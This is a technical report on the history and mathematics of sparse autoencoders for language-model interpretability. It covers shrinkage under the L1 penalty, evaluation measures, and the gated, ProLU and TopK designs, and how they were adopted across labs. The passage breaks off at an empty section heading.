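# Sparse autoencoder designs: who invented them and how they spread between AI labs and outside researchers

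## What a sparse autoencoder is, and who was building them in 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into many directions, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. Three groups developed the standard version for language models between December 2022 and October 2023: the AI safety company Conjecture, a loose group of researchers outside the large AI developers, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

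Researchers published six changes to the SAE's design or training between April 2024 and March 2025. Google DeepMind published two (gated and JumpReLU SAEs) and OpenAI one (TopK). Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, contributed end-to-end training, and researchers largely outside the labs contributed BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Much of this work stems from one defect in the 2023 version, where a term in the training objective makes the SAE underestimate the strength of whatever it detects.

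### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents the current token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The simplest way to interpret the vector is to take one entry, or neuron, at a time and look for the text that makes it large. This often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer, 512-neuron model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

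The leading explanation is superposition. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and if only a few concepts come up in any one piece of text. The directions overlap, but this does little harm when few are active together. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, so it responds to unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues found, for instance, a direction that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction was active. Inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed it, because 27 neurons had sizeable weights in it and the one whose activity tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

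Anthropic's team tried to train models without superposition, to the point of letting only one neuron fire at a time, and still got neurons with mixed meanings. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four contexts are equally common, each calls for a different next token, and the model has one on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for the first context alone, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The team turned instead to decomposing models that had already been trained.

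### The network and its training objective

*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a plain-language guide from June 2023, gives an example of what an SAE should find. In the example, a model predicts the word "prince" because its activation vector is the sum of twice a "royal" direction, half of a "male" direction and three times a "young" direction. An SAE has to find such directions, and the amount of each, from many unlabeled activation vectors.

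It does so in two steps. The encoder takes the activation vector x, subtracts a fixed offset b, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a second offset c, and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Each entry of f is the strength of one latent, a learned unit with its own direction. The raw score before the ReLU is the latent's pre-activation. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

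x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation vector has entries; Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons. Many papers call latents "features". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) uses "feature" only for the human concept that a latent may or may not capture. The distinction is useful because some latents match no concept that anyone can name.

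Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of all the latent strengths, where λ is a number the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the vector well by switching on very many latents at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

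Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, small. But L0 changes in jumps, and gradient training needs a smooth slope to follow, so they penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the copy. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each column of D at one.

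Older and more powerful algorithms exist for this problem, which mathematicians call sparse dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues tried several but preferred the simpler network, partly because it can handle very large datasets (they used 8 billion activation vectors). They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the language model itself can't read, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles the model's own layers.

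### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty does its job of keeping most latents silent, and it also distorts the ones that speak up. Take a single latent whose true strength is x = 3, and suppose its direction is already right. The SAE sets the strength f so as to minimise

(x − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression is −2(x − f) + λ, which equals zero at f = x − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent's output is 2.5. The loss is 0 + 3 = 3 at the correct value, f = 3, but only 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 at f = 2.5, so training settles on a value that is too low. This underestimation is called shrinkage, and some papers call it feature suppression.

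The amount lost is λ/2, whatever the latent's true strength. With λ = 1, a latent of strength 10 loses 5% of its value, a latent of strength 1 loses half, and a latent whose true strength is below 0.5 never turns on. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked through the one-latent case and then tested for the effect in practice. They trained SAEs of 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small open model with activation vectors of 512 entries. In every layer but the last, the SAE's copy averaged less than 90% of the length of the original vector.

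Wright and Sharkey first tried to repair the autoencoder after training. They froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired as before, and retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent without the L1 penalty. Reconstruction error fell by about 9%, and the damage to the language model's predictions fell by about 24%. Retraining only the scaling factors reduced them by 6% and 16%. How often a latent fired also mattered a good deal in Pythia, whereas in the one-latent theory it makes no difference. They suspected a second source of error, noise from neighbouring latents in the encoder, which their repair could not fix.

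Rescaling also cannot correct a latent's direction, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty may learn poor directions as well as poor strengths. The paper traces the problem to using the encoder's output both to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate how strong it is. These uses conflict because the decision needs a sparsity penalty, while the estimate is better without one.

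Many groups began with this problem, largely because it came from the loss function they had all inherited and anyone could confirm it by comparing two vector lengths. Raising λ to get fewer active latents also made the remaining ones less accurate. In *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), Anthropic's team described a revised loss that multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its direction, so the lengths no longer need to be fixed at one. This change does not address the subtraction, and the team acknowledged that "improving shrinkage is an area for improvement". That July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observed in *Jumping Ahead* that the new designs each add a threshold or gate that decides which latents to use, separately from estimating their strength.

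### How researchers score an SAE

L0, averaged over many tokens, measures how sparse an SAE is, and a lower L0 means fewer latents for a person to look at. Reconstruction error measures how good the copy is, but it treats all errors of the same size alike, including those that don't affect what the language model does next. Researchers therefore also run the language model with the SAE's copy in place of the real activation vector and record how much worse it predicts text. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, report this as the increase in loss. They also count the latents that are still alive, since some become dead during training, meaning they no longer activate on any input.

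Other papers convert the loss increase into a percentage called "loss recovered". A score of 100% means that the copy does as well as the original, and 0% means that it does no better than a vector of zeros. This score can make an SAE look better than it is, because it depends on how much the zeros would raise the loss. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and 3.1 with the SAE in place. If zeros would raise the loss to 4.0, the SAE recovers 90%. If zeros would raise it to 13.0, the same SAE recovers 99%. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents, and they advised readers to be very cautious about the numbers.

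Increasing sparsity tends to reduce fidelity, so researchers can learn little about a design from one measurement of each. In Anthropic's April 2024 post, which tested one method on a one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 lowered L0 from about 100 to 39 to 20, and loss recovered fell from 98% to 96% to 91%. To compare two designs, researchers train each at many settings and draw a curve of fidelity against L0. One design is "better at the same L0" if its copy is more faithful when both use equally many latents. If it is more faithful at every L0 on the plot, papers call it a Pareto improvement. The comparison is fair only if the designs also have the same dictionary size or use the same amount of computing. L0 can also be unstable. In some cases, Anthropic's team found that doubling the training time and halving the dictionary changed reconstruction error by less than 1% but L0 by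 30%.

None of these numbers measures whether a person can make sense of the latents. To test that, Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team score 412 samples on a scale that went up to 14, without knowing which were neurons and which were latents. Higher scores went to units with a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text that activated them and the tokens they made more likely. The median neuron sample scored 0 and the median latent sample scored 12. The gap is large, but it rests on one annotator and one tiny model.

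Automated scoring makes it possible to evaluate more latents. A language model reads examples of text on which a latent fires, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this method, which OpenAI researchers had developed, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one with the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, their latents scored much higher than neurons and several standard decompositions in the early layers, but the difference was close to zero by the final layer.

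Later work gives reasons for caution about all of these measures. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE quality scores are broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights. They got many latents that responded to a single token and others that they could not interpret, so careful reading may reveal a difference that the scores do not show. Chanin et al. needed a task with known answers, the first letter of every token, to find what they named feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. *Feature Hedging* (2025) takes it as given that SAEs consistently do worse than methods that learn from labelled examples. The curve of fidelity against L0 was the easiest measure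 to agree on, but it may not be the one that matters most to users.

### Where the 2023 version came from

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is much older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, was the immediate prompt for the 2023 work. It listed dictionary learning as one of three possible ways to deal with superposition.

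Conjecture answered first, in December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report on artificial data. They made up a set of directions, twice as many as the vectors had entries, and mixed a few at random to make each data point. They then checked whether an SAE could recover the directions. To their mild surprise, it could, as long as λ was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. The results on a small real language model looked quite different, and Sharkey later said he strongly suspected those SAEs hadn't been trained for long enough. The three followed up with a short slide deck, *Minor sparse coding update*, on work from January and February 2023, in which the results on an even smaller language model were more like those on the artificial data.

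Outside researchers then took up the work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication from June 2023, rewrote the experiment and released the new code on GitHub. It mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had already replicated the experiment. More posts that summer led to the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Sharkey supervised. It lists four affiliations: EleutherAI, a volunteer-founded open research group; MATS, a training programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, where Sharkey worked by then. The paper applied SAEs to two small Pythia models. Its encoder and decoder shared one matrix, which halved the memory they needed.

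Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Its SAE let the encoder and decoder differ, because the team found that this helped the encoder distinguish similar directions. It also periodically revived dead latents during training by pointing them at inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. The equations above describe this version, and most later papers use "baseline" to mean something close to it. The paper credits Sharkey and his co-authors with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one approach among several. It also includes a replication by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, who trained SAEs on a different one-layer model and released two of them with a tutorial.

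### Dating an origin and an adoption

Researchers in this field change affiliations quickly. Sharkey was listed under Conjecture in 2022 and under Apollo in 2023, and he mentored the MATS project on feature suppression that winter. Hoagy Cunningham was writing for Anthropic by April 2024. The workable rule is therefore to credit a design to the affiliation printed on the paper that first described it, regardless of where its authors worked before or since. A MATS affiliation needs some care because the mentor may work for a lab.

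Origin here means the first use of an idea in SAEs for language models, though the idea itself is often older. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey used a TopK rule to make autoencoders sparse long before OpenAI did, and Bricken and colleagues cite them for it. The JumpReLU function comes from a 2019 paper by Erichson and colleagues. Google DeepMind brought it into SAEs and found a way to train them with it.

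This report dates each design by its first public description, whether a blog post, a preprint or a conference paper, because conference publication can come months later. For example, the paper by Cunningham and colleagues appeared as a preprint in September 2023 and again in the proceedings of the 2024 ICLR conference, where it has a different first author and is cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

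Adoption has two levels. A group has tested a design if it has replicated it or run it as a comparison, and has used it if it has built the design into its own released or working dictionaries. The adoption lag is the number of months from a design's first public description to either event at another organisation. For the original SAE, the public replication came about six months after Conjecture's post, and Anthropic's published dictionaries came about ten months after it. Anthropic's team was already trying dictionary learning independently, so the ten months measure how long the published work took to appear, and only partly how long the idea took to spread.

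Estimates of adoption lag also depend on what organisations choose to disclose. The April 2024 *Circuits Updates* asks readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says that some of them will probably never become a paper. It also estimates that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them at Anthropic, so if one company doesn't publish, the work of about a third of the field can go unseen. The post came out two months after Wright and Sharkey posted their repair. It says the repair might plausibly help but that Anthropic does no fine-tuning after training, so the team knew of the outside idea and was not using it. Labs are rarely this explicit. More often, a lab announces a design it has already been using for an unknown time, so the announcement gives only the latest possible date of adoption. If a lab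 has published nothing about a design, it is unknown whether the lab adopted it.

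## Gated sparse autoencoders, from Google DeepMind

In April 2024, eight researchers at Google DeepMind published the gated sparse autoencoder, in which one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the part that selects latents, so it no longer lowers the strengths used to reconstruct the input.

Two months earlier, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey had proposed repairing a finished SAE by retraining different parts of it without the L1 penalty. Whenever they let the encoder change, many more latents became active, so they had to keep the encoder that had been trained with the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided this problem by not applying the penalty to the latents' activation strengths during training, so that the SAE would not need repair afterwards.

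### Two scores for each latent

A gated encoder computes two scores for every latent from the same activation vector x:

π = G(x − b) + g

m = ReLU(M(x − b) + h)

Here π is the gate score and m is the magnitude. G and M are matrices, and g and h are offsets. If a latent's gate score is above zero, its strength is m. Otherwise its strength is zero, whatever m is:

f = m where π > 0, and f = 0 elsewhere

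The decoder is the same as before, x̂ = Df + b. The team took the idea of gating from gated linear units, a component of many neural networks in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through.

A second encoder matrix would increase the SAE's parameters by half. The team avoided this by making each row of M a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of G, with a scale of e^r that the SAE learns separately for each latent. The gate and the magnitude then use the same direction but can differ in scale and offset. This adds only two parameters per latent to the baseline design.

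The training objective needs more care. The obvious choice is to penalise the number of open gates, but that number, like L0, changes in jumps and gives gradient training no signal. The team instead applied the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate score. On its own, this penalty would tend to push every gate score below zero and switch every latent off, so they added a third term that rewards useful gates:

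L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − (D′ReLU(π) + b′)‖²

The third term is the auxiliary loss, which measures how well the gate scores rebuild x when used as strengths. D′ and b′ are copies of the decoder's parameters that this term can't change. The gate therefore trains much like an ordinary SAE, and its scores shrink in the same way, but this does little damage because the decoder's real input is m. If the term could also change D, the shrunken scores would distort the directions.

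In the earlier example, where a latent has true strength 3 and λ = 1, the gate score settles at 2.5, which is enough to open the gate. The magnitude can settle at 3 because no penalty acts on it. A latent with true strength 0.4 stays off, as it would in the baseline. The gated design therefore keeps the L1 penalty's cutoff for weak latents without underestimating stronger ones.

The auxiliary loss requires running the decoder a second time, which adds 50% to the computation in each training step. Total training time usually grows by less than 50%, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations. The team also tested variants of the design on a one-layer model. Fidelity fell when they let the auxiliary loss update the decoder, and fell slightly when they removed the separate scale e^r. Giving the gate and the magnitude entirely separate matrices made the results slightly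 worse, despite the extra parameters.

### Why one cutoff is not enough

Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, contributed a toy example of a second advantage, unrelated to the L1 penalty. In the example, a latent should be on half the time, but its score is noisy because other directions overlap with it. The score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the latent should be off, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should be on.

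A ReLU latent has one cutoff, and its strength is how far the score exceeds that cutoff, times a scale. With a cutoff of 0, the strengths are right, but the latent fires in half of the cases where it should be silent. Raising the cutoff to 1 reduces this to about 16%, but a score of 2 now produces a strength of 1. Doubling the scale restores that strength to 2, but a score of 1.5 then produces 1 and a score of 2.5 produces 3. A gated latent can stay off for scores below 1 and still measure strength from 0.

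### What the experiments found

The team trained gated and baseline SAEs on three language models: GELU-1L, which has one layer; Pythia-2.8B, with 2.8 billion parameters; and Google's Gemma-7B, with 7 billion. They covered five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma. In each layer they tested the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP (the block of neurons that follows attention) and the residual stream (the running vector that every block adds its output to). Because gated SAEs take more compute to train, the team gave the baselines dictionaries 50% larger. On Gemma, the baselines had 196,608 latents and the gated SAEs had 131,072.

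The main claim is that at many sites gated SAEs need about half as many active latents to reach the same fidelity. The table pairs runs from layer 20 of Gemma-7B that recovered nearly the same share of the loss.

| Site | Baseline: L0 | Baseline: loss recovered | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 97.15% | 12.3 | 97.14% |
| MLP output | 56.8 | 87.23% | 24.4 | 87.81% |
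| Attention output | 32.6 | 85.95% | 14.8 | 85.85% |

In all three pairs the gated SAE used 43% to 45% as many latents as the baseline.

The comparison is less clean at other layers. In Gemma's residual stream at layer 27, no baseline run kept more than about 3% of its latents alive or recovered more than 62% of the loss, while the gated runs kept around 30% alive and recovered up to 90%. Part of that gap is due to how badly the baselines trained there. They mostly followed Anthropic's October 2023 recipe, and in the same month as the gated preprint, Anthropic described a newer recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead. A stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap.

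In the main text, the researchers claim an improvement at every site, but in an appendix they make an exception for one of Gemma's MLP or residual-stream sites. At the attention output of layer 27, two baseline SAEs with an average L0 of 0.0 recovered 121% of the loss. The researchers found that their text differed from the data Google had used to train Gemma, and that replacing the activation at this site with its average improved the model's predictions on that text. A high score at this site is therefore not evidence of a good SAE.

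The shrinkage result is clearer. The team computed γ, the number that an SAE's copies should be divided by to minimize their error. A value of 1 means no systematic bias, and a lower value means shrinkage. In the three pairs above, γ was between 0.80 and 0.90 for the baselines and within 0.005 of 1 for the gated SAEs. This measure is better than the ratio of lengths that Wright and Sharkey used, because an imperfect copy is shorter than the original even without shrinkage. An unbiased copy whose squared error is 10% of the original's squared length is about 95% as long as the original. Some of the shortfall Wright and Sharkey saw in Pythia-70m was therefore probably ordinary error.

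### Where the improvement comes from

Correcting shrinkage explained only a small part of the gain. The team froze the directions of trained baseline SAEs and learned a new scale and offset for each latent, much as Wright and Sharkey had done with scales. This removed the shrinkage but improved fidelity only a little, leaving a large gap to the gated SAEs. The researchers concluded that gated training also finds better directions for the encoder and decoder.

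The evidence for better decoder directions is weaker. Lewis Smith tested the dictionaries alone by discarding the encoders and using a slower search algorithm to choose the active latents for each vector. Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best baseline dictionary came close to the best gated one. Similarly, when Wright and Sharkey retrained a decoder without the sparsity penalty, its directions barely changed. The average cosine similarity between old and new directions was 0.983, where 1 means no change. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the encoder selects latents.

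The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that baseline SAEs have many latents that fire weakly, which raises L0 without improving the reconstruction much, and that removing these latents after training could close part of the gap with gated SAEs. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported supporting evidence in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They found that training an ordinary SAE with a low sparsity penalty and then discarding weak latents sometimes worked better than training it with a higher penalty from the start.

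### Are the latents as easy to interpret?

To check that the gain in fidelity had not made the latents less interpretable, the team showed them to raters in random order, without revealing which kind of SAE each came from. Raters answered no, maybe or yes to whether each latent had an explanation. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B.

With answers scored 0, 1 and 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The advantage came mainly from MLP outputs, where the difference was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. The team concluded only that the two kinds were comparable, which seems right for a study of this size. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model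 Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, the NeurIPS version) states that all the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of interpreting SAEs.

The study also leaves open whether the latents are useful. A gated latent can jump from zero to a sizeable strength, and nothing in the language model works that way. The researchers worried that a more flexible encoder might fit patterns the model does not use. They saw no sign of this on held-out text, but they did not test whether the latents correspond to steps in the model's computation. The jump also interferes with methods such as integrated gradients, which estimate a latent's effect by adding up many small changes along a path.

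### Who had the idea

Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the architecture and training method. According to the paper's statement of contributions, discussions with Smith about shrinkage inspired him. Arthur Conmy ran the main experiments with him. The researchers thanked Romeo Valentin for conversations about k-SVD, an older dictionary-learning algorithm that likewise works in two stages.

Glen Taggart reached a similar design independently. He posted *ProLU* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 23 April 2024. In an ordinary SAE the encoder's offset sets the cutoff and is also added to the strength, so a latent with a nonzero offset can be accurate at only one strength. Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, proposed using the offset only for the cutoff. With m as the score before the offset b is added:

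ProLU(m, b) = m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, and 0 otherwise

The offset now has no gradient, so Taggart tried two made-up gradients in its place. He tested them on layer 6 of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, using about 400 million tokens, and reported a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than with ordinary SAEs. He was unsure why it worked. Ordinary SAEs were still among the best on the quantities that training optimises, reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. He suspected that the substitute gradients happened to point closer to the real goal of a low L0.

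Unlike the gated design, ProLU keeps the L1 penalty on the strengths themselves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues described it as parallel work that did not address the problems of L1, and thanked Taggart for results that gave them more confidence in their own. In a reply to Taggart's post, one commenter wrote that a group at OpenAI had been working on "very similar things concurrently" by a slightly different route. Another commenter pointed out that he himself had introduced the activation function in a paper ten years earlier. That paper, on "zero-bias" autoencoders, used one fixed threshold, while Taggart's version learned a threshold for each latent.

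### Tests elsewhere, and a quick replacement

Within about two months, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared gated SAEs and ProLU with their own TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ProLU and about as well as gated SAEs. With 131,072 latents, TopK damaged GPT-2's predictions less than either. OpenAI then used TopK for its 16-million-latent dictionary of GPT-4. Anthropic ran its own replication of gated SAEs in June. These tests don't show whether any organisation outside Google DeepMind released a set of gated dictionaries.

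The groups also exchanged ideas informally. OpenAI's researchers thanked Taggart, Sharkey, Nanda and Vikrant Varma for discussions; Nanda and Varma had co-written the gated paper. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thanked Leo Gao of OpenAI in the conference version of the gated paper.

Google DeepMind also took an idea from a competitor, the length-weighted penalty in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

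Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i and ‖dᵢ‖ is its length. Anthropic's team believed this penalty was the most important change to its method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The penalty does not remove shrinkage, but it combines easily with a gate, since one can weight the gate scores by the same lengths. Google DeepMind improved the gated loss this way for the comparisons in its JumpReLU paper of July 2024, three months after Anthropic's post.

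That paper also replaced the gated design. Because the gate and the magnitude share a direction, a trained gated encoder is equivalent to a single score passed through a threshold function called JumpReLU. The lab found a way to train the threshold directly, and the new version needed neither the auxiliary loss nor the second run of the decoder. The NeurIPS 2024 version of the gated paper refers readers to the later work for a comparison with other designs.

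## TopK sparse autoencoders, from OpenAI

In June 2024, nine researchers at OpenAI published the TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. For each token, it keeps the k largest latent pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses k before training. Google DeepMind's gated SAE, published two months earlier, still needed an L1 penalty to determine which latents should be active. Because a TopK SAE selects them by rank, its training objective only has to measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs its input.

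### Keeping the k largest scores

The equations are shorter than those of the 2023 version:

f = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Df + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

In an SAE with four latents and k = 2, suppose token A produces pre-activations of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, and token B produces 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The SAE keeps the 5 and the 3 for token A, and the 0.9 and the 0.3 for token B. Each token has exactly two active latents, and nothing in the loss pushes their strengths down. If these scores are the true strengths and the directions do not overlap, an L1 penalty with λ = 1 would subtract 0.5 from each score, stopping at zero. Token A would keep two latents, at 4.5 and 2.5, and token B would keep one, at 0.4.

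The rule also makes λ unnecessary. A researcher who wants about 50 active latents from an L1 SAE has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and see which comes closest. For their L1 baselines, Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ and four learning rates. To compare designs at 128 active latents, they set k to 128 for TopK but had to interpolate between the L1 runs, because even with that many settings they could not hit a chosen L0 exactly.

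The example also shows a weakness. The SAE discards a score of 0.4 on token A but keeps 0.3 on token B, because the cutoff in effect moves from token to token so that exactly k latents pass it, regardless of how much the token contains. If token B involves only one concept, its second latent is probably noise. Gao and colleagues called the fixed count "likely suboptimal" and said they would rather constrain the average count.

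Training also fits the SAE to its particular k. When the team let more latents through a finished SAE than it had used in training, reconstruction improved for values slightly above k but became much worse at higher values. Adding a second reconstruction term that uses 4k latents, with a weight of one eighth, fixed this but made results at k slightly worse.

### A method from image recognition

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the rule of keeping only the k largest units at the University of Toronto, aiming to improve image classification. They argued that this rule guarantees a sparse result for every input, which the usual sparsity penalties do not.

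They trained 1,000 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and passed the units' activities to a simple classifier. With k = 25 the classifier got 1.35% of the test digits wrong, compared with 1.60% for the best competing method. The error was 1.54% at k = 40. At k = 10 it was 2.10%, because the units had begun to respond to whole digits instead of parts of them.

They also proved a condition under which one ranking is sure to find the right units. Each score is a unit's true strength plus interference from the other active directions. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, and the active strengths run from z₁ (strongest) down to z_k (weakest), the ranking succeeds whenever

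kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

With two active units of strength 5 and 3 and μ = 0.1, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.3, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct. With ten active units whose strengths range from 5 to 3, the left side is 1 and the right side is still 0.3, so the guarantee no longer holds. The condition is hard to meet, and OpenAI bases its case for TopK on experiments.

According to Gao and colleagues' statement of contributions, Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK, and Leo Gao carried out most of the architecture experiments. Goh had spent years looking for directions with clear meanings, and the paper cites his 2016 essay *Decoding the Thought Vector* alongside the 2023 work from Anthropic and Cunningham's group.

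### Reviving dead latents

Makhzani and Frey had already run into the main problem with a small k. Training reinforces the few units that rank highest early on, and the others never get updates that would improve them. Makhzani and Frey dealt with this by starting at k = 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

By 2024, dead latents were wasting much of the compute used to train large SAEs. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, and OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights, a method Anthropic had independently described in April. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

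AuxK descends from "ghost grads", which Anthropic described in January 2024. The idea is to train the dead latents on whatever the living ones have missed. In Anthropic's version, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the SAE's copy and its error, x − x̂.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and always has a slope.
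3. Scale the result to half the length of the error.
4. Measure the squared distance between the two, scale that to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The result was an SAE with very few dead latents, often none, at about twice the computing cost.

In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost grads had helped a great deal on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones in early tests. By April the team had stopped using ghost grads because its new recipe left few latents dead.

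OpenAI therefore took up in June a method that its inventors had just put aside, and made it much cheaper. AuxK picks the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a copy ê of the main error e = x − x̂. The full objective is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

A latent counts as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. The SAE has already computed every latent's score, so the extra term adds about 10% to the compute. In the team's tests, AuxK and the matched starting weights together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

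### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million latents. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and only 7% of the latents were dead. To make this practical, the researchers split the SAE 512 ways across their hardware and wrote sparse kernels, code that skips the zeros. They still ran out of compute before the SAE stopped improving.

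This SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual score, which uses replacing GPT-4's activations with zeros as its baseline. The team distrusted that score and instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE's reconstruction inserted. The answer was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, which makes the SAE look much worse than the 98.2% score does.

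They also fitted a formula for reconstruction error to SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents and an SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 1:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 32, this gives an error of about 0.36 for 1 million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term does not depend on n, so at k = 32 it stays at 0.20 however many latents the SAE has. The researchers had not expected this floor, because a large enough SAE can in principle copy anything. They guessed that activations contain some unstructured noise, which latents capture very slowly.

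### How it compared with the other designs

OpenAI's team ran most of its comparisons between TopK and other SAE designs on GPT-2 small. On reconstruction, TopK matched gated SAEs, beat ProLU, and beat ReLU by a margin that grew with dictionary size. At equal reconstruction error, TopK SAEs also did less damage to the language model's predictions than the other designs did. The same pattern appeared on GPT-4, though the team was less confident in those runs.

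OpenAI trained the rival designs itself, so it may have tuned them less carefully than its own. It did run the gated SAEs at five penalty weights and three learning rates. Its baselines also had about as few dead latents as its TopK SAEs, or fewer, so dead latents do not explain TopK's better results. Anthropic, which had no stake in either design, found gated and TopK SAEs about equal in its replication, which is a reason to discount the claim that TopK was best overall.

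Tom Dupré la Tour, who trained the gated and ProLU baselines, also tested why TopK SAEs outperform ReLU SAEs. He kept each SAE's choice of active latents and searched for the strengths that would give the best copy. For ReLU SAEs, these strengths were higher on average than the SAE's own, as expected from shrinkage. For TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and didn't raise or lower the strengths on average. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs. Google DeepMind had found much the same with gated SAEs, and in both cases more of the gain seems to come from which latents the SAE selects.

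### Measures beyond reconstruction

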